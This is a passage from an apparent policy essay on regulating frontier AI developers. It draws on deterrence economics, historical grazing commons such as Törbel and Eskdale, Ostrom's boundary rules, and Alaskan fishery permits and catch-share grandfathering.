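Purchasing officers' pay had no detectable effect on prices when the researchers did not account for monitoring. In the later period, when monitoring was lighter, hospitals that paid their officers well relative to their other job prospects bought supplies at lower prices. This fits the formula, since an official has little fear of losing a good salary if nobody is checking, and the salary may add little deterrence if the checks are strict enough to deter everyone. The estimates support the theory only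 modestly because they come from just 544 purchases.

Forfeitable rent therefore can't replace monitoring. In the weak-detection case, R would have to rise from $2 billion to $10 billion a year to restore the original limit. Giving evaluators permanent access would be cheaper, if it raised p from 0.05 to 0.25.

### A race that ends the game

Even a patient developer may put a low value on next year if it thinks one company will soon build an AI system so capable that the others cannot catch up, since a licence to compete would then be worthless. If its δ would otherwise be 0.8, and it sees a three-in-eight chance each year of the race ending this way, its δ falls to 0.5.

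Klein and Leffler found that no price premium can keep a firm honest if everyone knows when it will stop trading. The firm will cheat in its last year because it has nothing left to lose. Customers expect this and refuse to pay for quality that year, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating the year before either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. The premium can still work if the end date is uncertain, which is closer to the position of AI developers.

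A race between developers lowers the value of future access and raises the gain from releasing a few months early, so the threat of exclusion is weakest when they are most tempted to cut corners. A regulator could respond by raising p or by demanding a bond large enough to matter even to a company that cares only about this year.

### The drawback of an expensive commitment

A continuing commitment can also weaken the threat that enforces it. Suppose the $2 billion of rent is the developer's annual profit before paying for a safety team that costs C a year. The developer saves C by dropping the team for a year, and risks losing only $2 billion minus C a year, its profit after paying for the team. In the starting case, it keeps the team only if C is at most $1 billion. With p at 0.05, the limit is about $330 million.

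Unlike a continuing cost, a one-off entry fee does not reduce a developer's future rents, and the developer cannot get the money back by misbehaving. So the theory of forfeiture gives no reason to prefer continuing costs to a single payment. A continuing commitment is justified only if it reduces risk directly or makes violations easier to detect.

Klein and Leffler add that money a company has already spent works like a deposit if the company cannot recover it after losing its customers. Computing clusters are poor deposits while chips are scarce, because a developer that lost access could rent or sell its hardware to a rival. Expected growth makes the threat of losing access a stronger deterrent. If the developer in the starting case expected its rents to rise by 10 per cent a year, the threat would deter violations that would gain it up to about $3.7 billion, instead of $2 billion.

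All of this assumes the developer has rents to lose. Competition tends to remove them, so the rule works best in a market with few companies and high profits. A government that promoted competition in AI would have less to threaten developers with. Economists studying banking have looked for the same connection between profits and caution.

A bond could make up the difference. If the regulator takes a bond of B when it catches a violation, the largest gain it can deter rises by p × B. In the race case, a $4 billion bond would raise this limit from $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion. In principle, a large enough bond would let the regulator spend almost nothing on monitoring.

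Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, ask why employers rarely require workers to post bonds, yet spend heavily on monitoring them. Bank of America, for example, used 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor the 3,500 employees of its credit card division. They think the best explanations are legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale.

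They also discuss how whoever can seize a bond has a reason to invent a violation, which would be a serious problem for an AI regulator. Sending the money to a charity removes the profit, but an employer can still threaten to forfeit the bond unless the worker accepts lower pay. A government that could take $4 billion from an AI company, or end its access, could use the threat to obtain favours unrelated to safety. An independent court would reduce this danger but would also make punishment slower and less certain.

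### New names and newcomers

Losing access punishes a developer only if it cannot return under another name. Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm could not. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can, as in internet auctions and discussion groups where they could change their identity in a few keystrokes.

The model pairs people at random in each round. Each gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the partner loses 1. In every round some people leave and newcomers replace them, and everyone can look up the past conduct recorded under any name.

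When nobody can change names, almost everyone cooperates, because people refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round. When people can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. The solution is to require newcomers to cooperate with established members, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. People then lose enough by starting again that they prefer to protect the name they have.

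The dues apply to honest newcomers as well as returning cheats. If newcomers replace a tenth of the members each round, the average gain per round drops from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. Under a harsher rule, where everyone stops cooperating after any act of cheating, the first accident would end all cooperation.

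Dues can take many forms. On eBay, sellers would send goods to established buyers immediately but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear. A new AI developer might have to accept closer inspection for two years, or use smaller clusters until it had built up a record. This would be a loss if the developer was careful, and the regulator could not avoid that loss by designing the dues better, but it could limit the waste. In Friedman and Resnick's model, dues that pass from newcomers to established members waste less overall than dues that benefit nobody, so a fee that funded inspections would be better than an idle waiting period.

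Friedman and Resnick show that when some people are much richer than others, an entry fee can exclude the poor and still be too small to stop the rich from cheating and paying again. A $100 million fee could keep a start-up out but would barely matter to a developer with $5 billion a year at stake.

Frontier developers cannot change identity as easily as people on the internet, because they need vast amounts of hardware and a company that suddenly appeared would stand out in such a small field. The dues could therefore be lighter than in an anonymous market, although founders and staff can still leave a disgraced company and start another.

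Friedman and Resnick's remedy is an identity that each person can obtain only once. A bad record then stays with the person who earned it, and newcomers no longer have to suffer for other people's misconduct. For AI companies, the equivalent would be a register that links a developer's record to its owners and senior managers. The yearly statement in the July FRONTIER Act would have named a company's main owners, which is some of the information such a register would need.

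## Grazing commons: rights tied to winter feed, and other entry rules

Dues for new AI developers are still theoretical, but for centuries farming villages in the Alps and England enforced entry rules for common pastures, and many of those rules tied access to a yearly cost.

The villages needed these rules to protect shared pasture. A farmer who put an extra cow on it got all of that cow's milk, while everyone's animals had a little less grass, so each farmer had a reason to graze more animals than the land could feed. A developer that cuts corners on safety is in a similar position, because it keeps the profit from an early release while other people bear much of the risk.

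One way to limit grazing on a commons was the winter-feed rule, under which a person could graze only as many animals in summer as their own holding could feed in winter.

### Törbel's summer pasture

Törbel is a village in Valais, in southern Switzerland. Its high pasture, or alp, lies above 2,000 metres and is free of snow only in summer. In *What Alpine Peasants Have in Common*, the anthropologist Robert Netting (1976) used village records going back to the thirteenth century to explain why the alp stayed in common ownership while families owned their meadows and grain fields privately.

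Twenty-two residents of Törbel formed an association on 1 February 1483 to regulate the alp, the forest and the waste land, and closed all three to outsiders. An outsider who bought a farm in the village gained no right to graze the alp or cut timber, and the existing members decided whether to admit him. Rules written in 1517 then limited the members themselves. Each citizen could graze only as many cows on the alp as he could feed through the winter, and anyone who tried to graze more faced a severe fine. The village was still enforcing this limit when Netting wrote, more than 450 years later.

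Törbel's cows spent the winter indoors, eating hay their owners had cut from their own meadows. A family with enough hay for four cows could send four up the mountain the following summer. If it sold a meadow and had hay for only three, its limit fell to three. A rich villager could not buy twenty cows in spring, fatten them on the common grass and sell them in autumn unless he had enough hay to keep twenty through the winter.

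The winter-feed rule was simple because nobody had to estimate how much grass the alp could grow, but this also meant it could allow overgrazing. If the village makes H tonnes of hay and a cow eats h tonnes over the winter, its farmers may send H/h cows to the alp. This prevents overgrazing only if H/h is no more than K, the number of cows the alp can feed. In an invented example, 360 tonnes of hay at 2 tonnes a cow gives a limit of 180 cows, which is safe on an alp that can feed 200. If irrigation and manure raise the hay harvest by a fifth, the limit becomes 216, and the farmers can overgraze the alp without breaking the rule.

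Törbel's farmers irrigated and manured their meadows, but they also watched the alp closely. Owners walked up on Sundays to look at their cows, and poor grazing soon led to less milk and cheese.

Cattle owners also had to spend a few days each year working on the alp, clearing paths, repairing corrals after avalanches, cleaning springs and spreading manure. Netting's later *Unequal Commoners* traces the written requirement for this yearly work back to 1483. Before they could use the alp, villagers also had to do yearly tasks unrelated to the pasture, such as supplying the priest's house with fuel. A village that controls access to something everyone needs can attach unrelated duties to that access, and a government that controls access to computing clusters could do the same.

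### Counting animals in England

Under the winter-feed rule, a commoner could graze only as many animals on the common as his own land could support through the winter. English lawyers called this levancy and couchancy, from the French for getting up and lying down. Manor courts, where tenants served as jurors, enforced the rule. In 1667 the court at Laxton in Nottinghamshire fined a man 5 shillings for overstocking the commons with sheep, "having more in summer than he maintained in winter", according to the University of Nottingham's *Grazing, pasture and common land*.

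Winchester and Straughton's *Eskdale Case Study* (2007) describes how a Lake District valley applied the rule. The Eskdale court appointed officers called pounders, who impounded stray animals and counted each farmer's stock in winter. An order of 1694 set the counts for 24 January and 1 March. The pounders could then use these counts in summer to tell who was grazing too many animals.

A farmer could get round the rule by buying hay from outside, so in 1736 the court ordered tenants to graze only the animals they had wintered on their own land, and to buy no more than five shillings' worth of fodder. The fine was 21 shillings, about three times the usual 6s. 8d. A similar order in 1749 raised the fine to £1 19s. 10d., just below the customary maximum for a manor court. A rule based on the number of safety staff would need a comparable clause, or a developer could borrow researchers from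 another company for the day of the count.

Offenders did not always pay the full amount. In 1750 the Eskdale court charged a farmer the standard 6s. 8d. for grazing animals he had wintered outside the manor, then halved it. That left him paying about a twelfth of the sum the court had threatened the year before.

The last written order applying the rule in Eskdale dates from 1778. In 1839 a tithe commissioner, an official who assessed farm produce for church dues, reported that farmers there and in nearby valleys had far more sheep than the land could keep in good condition. They sent many of their young sheep to winter on distant enclosed farms, a practice the court had punished in the previous century. Yet the court met until at least 1859 and was still appointing pounders. Its officers may have kept policing the common informally, but they brought few offenders before it.

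The rule worked well while a village enforced it. Farmers had to keep qualifying, since each summer's grazing depended on the farm's capacity to feed animals in winter. Neighbors could easily check compliance because cows and haystacks are hard to hide. The rule also protected the pasture directly by limiting each farmer's summer herd to the number of cows the farm could feed through winter.

Unlike the education in Spence's model, the winter-feed rule could work without distinguishing good farmers from bad ones. Hay cost a greedy farmer as much as a public-spirited one, and both would gladly have paid for it, but the rule kept both from overloading the pasture. It is an example of premise 3, that the activity a member pays for lowers the risk. It is not evidence for premise 2, that careful members can bear the cost more easily.

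Healey (2015), in *Co-operation and conflict*, doubts that historians can be sure how well such rules worked on English commons, though the long life of many commons suggests that they could work. Enforcement between neighbours could also be dangerous. In 1576 Richard Sheppard beat Matthew Todd with a long piked stave for trying to drive his sheep off a disputed hillside in Westmorland.

### Who had no right to graze

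When grazing rights depended on how much hay a person had, the people with the most land got the most rights. A farmer with enough hay to feed twenty cows through the winter could graze that many on the common, while a labourer who had no meadow could not graze any.

Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *Who had access to common land?*, checked how many English labourers had common rights by matching the owners and tenants of land and cottages to their occupations. In 1798, Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire had 53 houses that each carried the right to graze two cows, a bullock and six sheep. Labourers made up 64 per cent of the men in the village but owned only 2 to 3 per cent of these houses and made up 13 to 18 per cent of the tenants. Farmers rented 69 per cent of the houses, and some rented as many as five. Other villages in the south-east Midlands gave similar results, and Shaw-Taylor concludes that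 about 85 per cent of agricultural labourers had no access to common land by the end of the eighteenth century.

Weston Turville's cottages carried rights to graze fixed numbers of animals, so this figure does not measure the effect of the winter-feed rule. Both systems excluded labourers because they tied grazing rights to property, either a meadow or a particular cottage.

Other historians think the poor had more access than this. *'The Bull is Half the Herd'* cites writers from 1738 to 1993 who argued that small cottagers and landless labourers suffered significant losses when enclosure turned the open fields into private land. Shaw-Taylor's counts are strong evidence for the villages they cover, but those villages are in one region and the counts are late. Healey, writing about 1500 to 1700, thinks most people in areas with commons had some kind of access, which could include gathering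 fuel, but that the valuable grazing rights may have been quite restricted.

Some of the exclusion was deliberate. In 1542 the manor of Great Horwood in Buckinghamshire limited cottagers to two cattle, a mare and a calf. In the same decade, Millom in Cumberland barred lodgers and squatters from grazing any animals. *Transformation and diversity*, a study of five Swiss regions by Haller, Bertogliati and colleagues, found that members' summer grazing depended on how many animals they could feed through the winter, and that residents called Hintersassen had limited or no use of the commons. Local elites helped manage the land and used it to secure their influence, but they remained accountable to the other members.

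Laxton had the opposite rule on its two small commons, where only the tenants of certain cottages, poor people with no land in the open fields, could graze animals. Until 1908 each tenant could keep 20 sheep or the equivalent in cattle or horses. A regulator worried about premise 5, the harm of keeping out new developers, could similarly reserve some computing power for small companies.

### Fixed numbers and the sale of rights

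Villages gradually replaced the winter-feed rule with stints, which gave each holding a fixed number of animals and left less room for interpretation than the old rule. Healey cites a 1591 survey of 29 southern English manors, 21 of which already relied on stints alone. According to Shaw-Taylor, a cottage most often had a stint of two cows and perhaps six to ten sheep, while a farmer might have one cow for every 30 acres in the open fields.

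But a stint was a permanent allowance, so by adopting stints the village dropped the continuing commitment to keep enough winter feed. A farmer who ploughed up his meadow could still graze the same number of animals, even if he could no longer feed them in winter.

Fixed numbers could also become outdated. At Wasdalehead, near Eskdale, each share of the common entitled a farmer to graze one cow or 15 sheep. In an 1807 dispute, one side complained that farmers had switched from cattle to sheep and that the common could not support them all. By custom, a farmer who exceeded his share paid sixpence for each extra share to neighbours who had not used all of theirs. The injured party said a share was worth ten times that, so farmers with large flocks could overgraze the common and still profit. A rich AI company could similarly pay a small fine and keep breaking the rule.

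Stints also made grazing rights easier to sell. Winchester and Straughton (2010) argue in *Stints and sustainability* that stinting turned a common right into a potentially profitable commodity that an owner could transfer separately from the farm it had belonged to.

In the twentieth century, Parliament extended this change by accident. The Commons Registration Act 1965 required everyone with grazing rights to register the number of animals they could graze. After registration, a farm's capacity to keep animals over the winter no longer mattered, according to the British government's *Commons Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*. In 1968 the owners of a farm beside Tawna Down registered rights for 10 cattle and 30 sheep. A later owner sold those rights in 1987 without selling any of the land, according to the case summary in the Weekly Law Reports' *Bettison and another v Langton and others* (2001).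 The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 2001 that registration had made such sales possible. Under the old law, a right with no fixed number of animals would have ceased to exist if it was separated from its farm.

The buyer could live far from the common and have little contact with the people who managed it. The Foundation for Common Land's *Severance* describes large numbers of rights being sold separately by the end of the century. Parliament banned such sales on Dartmoor in 1985 and elsewhere from 28 June 2005, with a few exceptions, including leases of up to two years. The ban did not undo earlier sales.

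A regulator could repeat this mistake by converting a developer's safety work into a fixed allowance of computing power. The developer might keep the allowance after dismissing its safety team, or even sell the allowance, as holders of some fishing permits can.

### Entry rules in fisheries, canals and forests

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used the term boundary rule for any rule that sets who may enter and use a shared resource. Her *Using Rules as Tools to Cope with the Commons* (2005) describes how researchers read hundreds of case studies of fisheries, irrigation systems and forests and recorded the rules in each. They found 23 personal attributes and 13 other conditions that groups had used to decide who could enter. These included living nearby, belonging to a caste, passing a skill test, winning a lottery and continuing to use the resource.

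Edella Schlager, a member of the team, studied 44 groups of inshore fishers. Thirty-three had at least one boundary rule, and these groups tended to solve their shared problems more effectively than the 11 that had none. All 33 combined several requirements. Thirty admitted only people who lived in a nearby community, and two-thirds required a particular type of fishing equipment. Schlager found no single requirement associated with better results. Her study therefore supports having some boundary rule, but is not evidence for choosing one that imposes a yearly cost.

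Ostrom argues that residence rules succeed because people who live near each other expect to stay and want to be trusted. In the deterrence formula, they have a high δ because they value future access, and a high p because their neighbours notice cheating. Selling licences to strangers can lower both, and Ostrom warns that it may reduce trust and make enforcement more expensive. AI developers are few and know a lot about one another, but a race to build a decisive system could still give them a low δ.

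Shui Yan Tang studied 43 irrigation systems, some of which admitted anyone who owned land in the area. Fewer than 40 per cent of these had well-maintained canals and users who followed the rules. Among systems that had other entry requirements, alone or combined with land ownership, more than 90 per cent did. A gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Owning land is something like passing a one-off audit, since the owner qualifies without doing anything more for the canal. Tang's result therefore seems to support continuing commitments, but government management may explain the poor results, because all 15 government-run systems relied on land ownership alone. Ostrom also describes a study of more than a hundred irrigation systems in Nepal, in which farmers' crude structures of mud, rock and sticks produced better harvests than concrete and iron ones run by national agencies.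 Some of the other requirements in Tang's study, such as belonging to a local organisation, may also have required members to contribute little each year.

Of these studies, *How do Local Institutions Mediate Market and Population Pressures on Resources?* (Agrawal and Yadama, 1997) comes closest to testing recurring payments. It examined 279 councils that managed village forests in the Kumaon region of northern India. The number of months a council paid a guard was the most important variable affecting the condition of its forest. The number of council meetings and the number of residents also mattered.

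A village has to keep paying a guard, but the whole village shares the cost, and the guard's job is to catch people who break the rules. The finding therefore supports paying for permanent monitoring, such as evaluators based at an AI company, at least as well as it supports requiring each developer to employ a safety team.

Other studies in Ostrom's chapter suggest that the need for guards grows with a system's size. In the Philippines, 6 of 30 irrigation systems under 50 hectares had created a guard position, compared with 7 of the 10 systems over 100 hectares. Farmers' monitoring of one another was often too weak on its own. In Tang's study, only five of the 11 farmer-run systems without a guard had high compliance.

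Agrawal and Yadama point out a difficulty in interpreting their result. A village has to raise the money for a guard, so one that hires a guard probably cares about its forest already, and its residents might have cut fewer trees even without one. A village whose forest is in good condition may also have more to spend on guarding it. Agrawal and Yadama used structural equation analysis, a statistical method, to separate influences that run in both directions, but it depends on assumptions about which factors affect which. Assigning guards to villages at random would have given much stronger evidence.

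Schlager's comparison has a similar weakness. Fishers who trust one another may find it easier both to agree on a boundary rule and to share the fishing fairly. The 11 groups without rules may have lacked that trust, in which case imposing a rule on them might have achieved little.

The cases may also overrepresent groups that lasted. Ostrom's team relied on existing studies by anthropologists, historians and others, and Schlager could use only those with enough information. Researchers are more likely to come across a fishery that has lasted for generations than one that collapsed within ten years and left no records. If many of the failed groups also had boundary rules, the rules would look more effective than they were. Ostrom does describe many failures, and concludes that nobody can claim that all local efforts work well.

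Netting offers an explanation of Törbel's success that relies less on the rules. The alp was large, unproductive and hard to improve, so dividing it into private plots would have required expensive fences and more herders for little gain. The village was also fairly free of outside control. The villagers had good reason to keep sharing the pasture and might have done so under a different limit on cows.

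Haller and colleagues argue that Ostrom's account pays too little attention to power and to changes outside the community. In all five Swiss regions, farmers were selling cheese, meat or timber to distant towns by the time they wrote down their rules, and growing trade put pressure on the land. Better-off families strongly influenced the rules. A boundary rule can therefore last for centuries because it serves the people who control it, so its age does not prove it was the best way to protect the pasture.

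### How AI differs from a pasture

The winter-feed rule worked because a cow eats a fairly predictable amount of hay. No such ratio connects a developer's safety staff to the danger of its models. A model from a developer with 500 safety researchers can be just as capable of designing a weapon as a model from a developer with five. Whether the larger team makes its model less dangerous in use depends on what the team does. The harm is also less gradual, because a single model could cause a catastrophe, while one extra cow does little damage to an alp.

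A rule closer to the villagers' would tie a developer's permitted activity to a resource it could run out of. For instance, the law could allow a company to run only as many AI agents as it could monitor. A company that dismissed half its monitoring staff would then have to switch off half its agents. The SAFE AI Act's draft duty to maintain specified levels of human oversight could take this form.

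Such a limit would only help with harms that monitors can recognise in time. A company could also raise its limit cheaply by using AI models as monitors, much as a farmer could by buying hay from the next valley. The law would then have to specify which monitors counted, and officials would need access to the company to check because rival developers, unlike neighbouring farmers, cannot see what is running on each other's computing clusters.

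Overgrazing in Törbel meant less milk for the association's members, who had made the rules themselves, so they had good reason to watch each other and impose fines. By contrast, most of the people an AI-assisted attack could harm have no say in how developers work. If developers wrote their own entry rule, they would want to prevent accidents that might damage the whole industry, but they could ignore many of the risks to everyone else.

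English commons had a version of this problem. Eskdale's court recorded overstocking as a wrong to the common or to other commoners, and it rarely dealt with the survival of particular plants or animals. On many commons in England and Wales, conservation entered the rules only because outsiders introduced it. Since the 1990s, according to History & Policy (2011), government agencies have negotiated agreements with farmers that limit grazing to conserve nature, and the number of sheep on some hillsides has fallen sharply.

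## Fishery licences: access earned by past and present participation

Modern fisheries provide more and better measured evidence on entry rules than the old commons. A fishery open to anyone is prone to overuse for the same reason as an open pasture. A regulator can protect the fish by closing the season once the fleet has caught a set total, but crews then race to catch as much as they can before the closure. By the early 1990s Alaska's main halibut grounds were open for only a few days a year, and crews went out in dangerous weather because each day was a large part of the season.

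Governments have limited fishing with licences or permits, which restrict who may fish, and with catch shares, which give each holder a percentage of the year's total catch. Holders can take their share at any time in the season, so they gain less by hurrying. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (*Nature*, 2017), Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith matched each of 39 US fisheries that had catch shares with a similar fishery that had none. They compared each pair before and after the change and found strong evidence that catch shares lengthen the season. After Alaska introduced halibut quotas in 1995, the halibut season lasted about eight months.

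The evidence on fish stocks is more mixed. *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?* (Lynham, 2013) cites one study in which fisheries with catch shares were less likely to have collapsed, and another in which stocks grew in 60 per cent of such fisheries and kept shrinking in the rest. Regulators may also become more careful. *Property Rights, Regulatory Capture, and Exploitation of Natural Resources* (Costello and Grainger, 2015) found that regulators manage fisheries more conservatively where firms hold strong individual rights.

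A guaranteed share of computing power would probably do less to ease a race between AI developers than a catch quota does among fishermen. A fisherman with a quota can sell his halibut in October as well as in May, but a developer that releases its model six months late may lose customers for good.

Most of these benefits come from capping the total catch and dividing it in advance, regardless of who receives the shares. Regulators still have to choose the recipients, and most have chosen people who were already fishing.

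### Alaska's points for past fishing

In the 1960s Alaska's salmon runs were poor, fishers' revenue fell, and a growing number of crews came from other states. Alaska amended its constitution in 1972 to allow limits on entry, passed the Limited Entry Act in 1973 and introduced permits in 1975. *Rural is not a proxy* (Donkersloot and Agli, 2024) describes a key aim of the law as keeping fishing rights with people who depended on fishing.

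The state therefore scored applicants on their history in the fishery. The Alaska Administrative Code's *Point system for designated fisheries* allows up to 20 points for participation in a fishery and up to 20 for economic dependence on it. The table gives some of the points for the drift fishery of Bristol Bay, in south-west Alaska, where crews catch salmon in nets from small boats.

| Applicant's record | Points |
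|---|---|
| Held a gear licence and fished at least three weeks in 1972 | 5 |
| The same in 1971 | 5 |
| The same in 1970 | 3 |
| The same in 1969 | 3 |
| Earned at least 60 per cent of income from the fishery in 1972 | 6 |
| Earned between 20 and 60 per cent in 1972 | 3 |
| Earned at least 80 per cent in 1971 | 4 |
| Earned between 40 and 80 per cent in 1971 | 2 |

An applicant who fished in all four years would have received 26 of these points if he earned 85 per cent of his income from the fishery in 1971 and 1972, and 19 if he earned 30 per cent.

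The qualifying years all ended before the Act passed, so nobody could raise their score by fishing more. But applicants still had to prove their record. *The Impact of Fisheries Reform* (Meredith 2018), a dissertation on Alaskan fishing communities, reports that 29 per cent of eligible rural Alaskans did not apply because of cultural and logistical barriers. Critics claimed that fishers from other states had anticipated the law and kept better paperwork. After a lawsuit, the state issued more permits to rural Alaskans, but many of these could not be transferred and expired when the holder died.

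Holders of ordinary permits could sell them, give them away or leave them to their children. A fisherman with the maximum score for dependence in 1972 could sell his permit in 1976 to a Seattle teacher who wanted to fish in the summer holidays. The points system assessed only the first holder of each permit.

### How permits left the villages

Donkersloot and Agli report that the share of Bristol Bay's drift permits held locally fell from 38 per cent in 1975 to 18 per cent in 2019. The local share of setnet permits, which allow people to fish with nets anchored at the shore, fell from 63 to 36 per cent over the same period. Donkersloot and Agli also matched permit records with the shareholder list of the Bristol Bay Native Corporation, which Congress created to settle Alaska Native land claims. Its shareholders held 42 per cent of the two kinds of permit combined in 1980 and 25 per cent in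 2019.

A permit is often worth more to an outsider than to a villager. Local crews tend to have smaller, cheaper boats and earn less from each permit, so a newcomer with a better boat can offer more for a permit than it would earn a villager. Villagers also find it harder to borrow. Since 1975 drift permits have sold for about $115,000 on average and setnet permits for about $35,000, so a family that sells in a bad year may never be able to buy back in.

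These figures alone do not show that the right to sell caused the decline, since young people might have left the villages anyway. A family that sells its permit may also have been less attached to the village to begin with. Meredith dealt with this by finding people who had little or no chance to sell. In 2016 she surveyed 982 people connected with nine Bristol Bay communities, including original permit holders and two comparison groups:

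- holders of the non-transferable permits that followed the lawsuit
- younger brothers and sisters of permit holders, who were under 18 in 1975 and so mostly too young to have the fishing record the state required

The results of both comparisons were in the same direction. Children and grandchildren of families that had received a permit they could sell were about 30 per cent more likely to have left the village, or roughly three more descendants per family living elsewhere. They were also less likely to fish, whether for sale or for food.

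Leaving was not always a loss. Descendants of women eligible for setnet permits were about 25 per cent more likely to have formal jobs. Descendants of men eligible for drift permits, the more valuable kind, had no such gain, and neither group was significantly more likely to finish college.

The comparison with holders of non-transferable permits is better evidence about the right to sell than the comparison between siblings. Older siblings differed from younger ones in receiving a permit at all, as well as in being free to sell it. However, Meredith reached only 51 holders of non-transferable permits, and most of their permits were for setnets. Her results make it likely that the right to sell weakened families' ties to fishing, but they don't show how much of the fall in local ownership it explains.

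A saleable right tends to move from the people it was meant to reward to the people who can pay most for it. If careful developers held saleable computing allowances, a rich but careless developer could buy those allowances. Even if the government banned such sales, the careless developer could buy a whole company that held an allowance. The regulator would therefore have to make the new owner keep up the old owner's safety work.

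### Owners who must be on board

Federal regulators tried to prevent this drift when they designed the Alaska halibut quotas. A person who holds quota for an ordinary catcher boat must generally be on board when the boat catches the fish. A buyer who did not receive quota at the start must have spent at least 150 days working in a commercial fishing crew. Buyers have to meet the crew requirement only once, but the duty to be on board recurs every season, which makes the quota less attractive to investors who do not want to go to sea.

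The regulators exempted many of the people the rule would have affected most. Owners of quota for freezer vessels could lease it out, and other owners could do so in special cases such as illness. People and companies that received quota free at the start could hire a skipper to catch it if they owned a large enough share of the boat. A skipper who pays the owner part of the value of the catch is in much the same position as a tenant, so this exemption allowed something close to leasing. In 2014 the regulators stopped most original recipients from using hired skippers for quota acquired after February 2010, but still allowed it for quota acquired earlier.

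In the small coastal communities of the Gulf of Alaska that are eligible to hold quota collectively, the number of residents owning halibut quota fell from 707 in 1995 to 235 in 2021. The Nature Conservancy's *Alaska’s economy lost billions in fisheries earnings over the last 50 years* attributes this mainly to consolidation, in which fewer people own larger shares. An owner-on-board rule cannot prevent consolidation, because a fisherman who buys out four neighbours can still be on his own boat. We cannot tell from these counts whether the rule slowed the loss, because there was no similar halibut programme without the rule to compare them with.

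Salmon permits carried a milder duty. The holder had to be present when the crew delivered the fish, and could lease out the permit only in a medical emergency. Meredith nevertheless found signs that illegal leasing was fairly common. Thirty per cent of the drift permit owners in her survey had no seaworthy drift boat. Some of them joined an outside captain's boat in return for part of the catch, which met the duty to be present but left someone else running the business.

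The halibut exemptions suggest a danger that a new commitment for AI developers could end up applying only to newcomers, if existing developers won relief from it. Existing developers would have the strongest case for relief, since they had built their businesses without the commitment, and the most money to argue that case.

### Catch history as a measure of commitment

Lynham compiled the rules that governments used to allocate tradable catch shares in 158 major fisheries that had adopted them by 2004. About 54 per cent relied entirely or almost entirely on catch history, and 91 per cent used it for at least part of the allocation. His counts by country imply a higher figure, 154 of the 158. Only 3 per cent relied on auctions alone and 6 per cent on equal shares.

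Grandfathering gives existing users free rights in proportion to their past use. It wins the support of people who could otherwise block the scheme, and it may also encourage investment. Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2011), in *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*, argue that fishers find and improve stocks partly because they expect to keep the benefits, and that auctions weaken this incentive by taking some of those benefits.

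When New Zealand gave out fishing quota in 1986, its guiding principle was to reward "commitment" to a fishery. For inshore fish, the government measured commitment by catches from 1982 to 1984 and let each fisherman choose his best two years. Fishermen who had caught less to spare a shrinking stock therefore looked less committed than those who had not held back. Several stocks were in such poor condition that the government then had to buy back some of the quota it had given away. Fishermen asked such high prices at auction that the government obtained only about a quarter of the cuts it needed, and it had to use fixed-price offers and compulsory reductions for the rest.

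Other governments added measures of capacity. In 1976, the Netherlands based its first flatfish quotas on catch history alone, but the next year it gave half the weight to engine power. Iceland distributed a third of its capelin quota by the size of each boat's hold. These measures show that an owner has spent money, but a powerful engine can also help its owner overfish.

A government that allocated computing clusters in proportion to past use would repeat New Zealand's mistake, because the developers that had raced hardest would be among those receiving the most.

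### The race to build up a history

Fishers who expect a rule based on catch history have a reason to catch more before it begins. Costello and Grainger (2022), in *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, worked out how large this effect could be.

Their model has two periods. In the first, anyone may fish without limit. In the second, the government may introduce tradable quotas and give each firm free rights worth

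A = F + θe

where e is the number of tonnes the firm caught in the first period, F is a fixed amount for every firm, and θ is the reward for each tonne of past catch. Under ordinary grandfathering F is zero and θ is positive. If the government gives everyone the same amount, θ is zero. If it auctions all the rights, both are zero.

If a firm sees no prospect of quotas, it stops fishing when one more tonne would cost as much to catch as it sells for. If the firm expects quotas, another tonne also earns it future rights worth δωθ today, where θ is the value of those rights if the government introduces the scheme, ω is the chance that it does, and δ is the discount for having to wait. The firm therefore keeps fishing until the loss on the last tonne equals δωθ.

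Suppose fish sell for $1,500 a tonne, θ is $500, δ is 0.9 and the scheme is certain to happen. An extra tonne is then worth $1,500 plus $450, so the firm will spend up to $1,950 to catch it. If the firm thinks the scheme has an even chance, the limit is $1,725.

Costello and Grainger applied the model to fishing on the high seas, beyond any country's waters. They used 2018 satellite tracking data on 4,898 vessels, treated each vessel as a firm, and inferred its productivity from its estimated catch. The table shows where the fishery settles before any quotas begin, depending on what the firms expect. The last row is a benchmark in which quotas start at once.

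| Situation | Fish stock (million tonnes) | Yearly catch (million tonnes) | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms expect no regulation | 32 | 4.8 | $3.6 billion |
| Firms expect quotas based on past catch | 18 | 3.4 | $1.8 billion |
| Firms expect reverse-grandfathering | 38 | 5.0 | $4.1 billion |
| Quotas start at once | 51 | 4.6 | $4.8 billion |

When firms expect quota shares based on past catch, their profits are half as large and the fish stock is 45 per cent smaller than with no regulation. The catch is also smaller, even though every firm fishes harder, because fewer fish remain to breed. In a longer simulation, in which firms anticipate the quotas for 20 years, the stock also takes years longer to recover after the quotas begin.

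These figures come from a simulation, and some of its assumptions make the effect larger. The simulated firms are certain that quotas are coming and know the formula, but real firms would be unsure of both. Costello and Grainger also assume that in 2018 the firms did not yet expect a scheme. If some did, the catches used to measure their productivity were too high.

There is some direct evidence of similar behaviour. *A Tale of Two Clams* compared two similar fisheries. Firms in one expected a change in regulation and acted strategically, and their productivity suffered, while productivity in the other fishery did not. Lynham notes that between 1985 and 1987 Icelandic boat owners could temporarily swap their quota for limits on fishing effort, increase their catch, and use it to claim a bigger quota. Costello and Grainger cite another case, in which fishing more than doubled in an area that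 a government had announced as a future marine reserve.

### Rewarding restraint

Alaska responded by counting only years that had already passed. This works if nobody anticipated the rule and the records exist. By contrast, the European Union announced its carbon market in 2001 and opened it in 2005, with free permits based on emissions from 2001 to 2004. Companies therefore had four years in which polluting more could earn them more permits.

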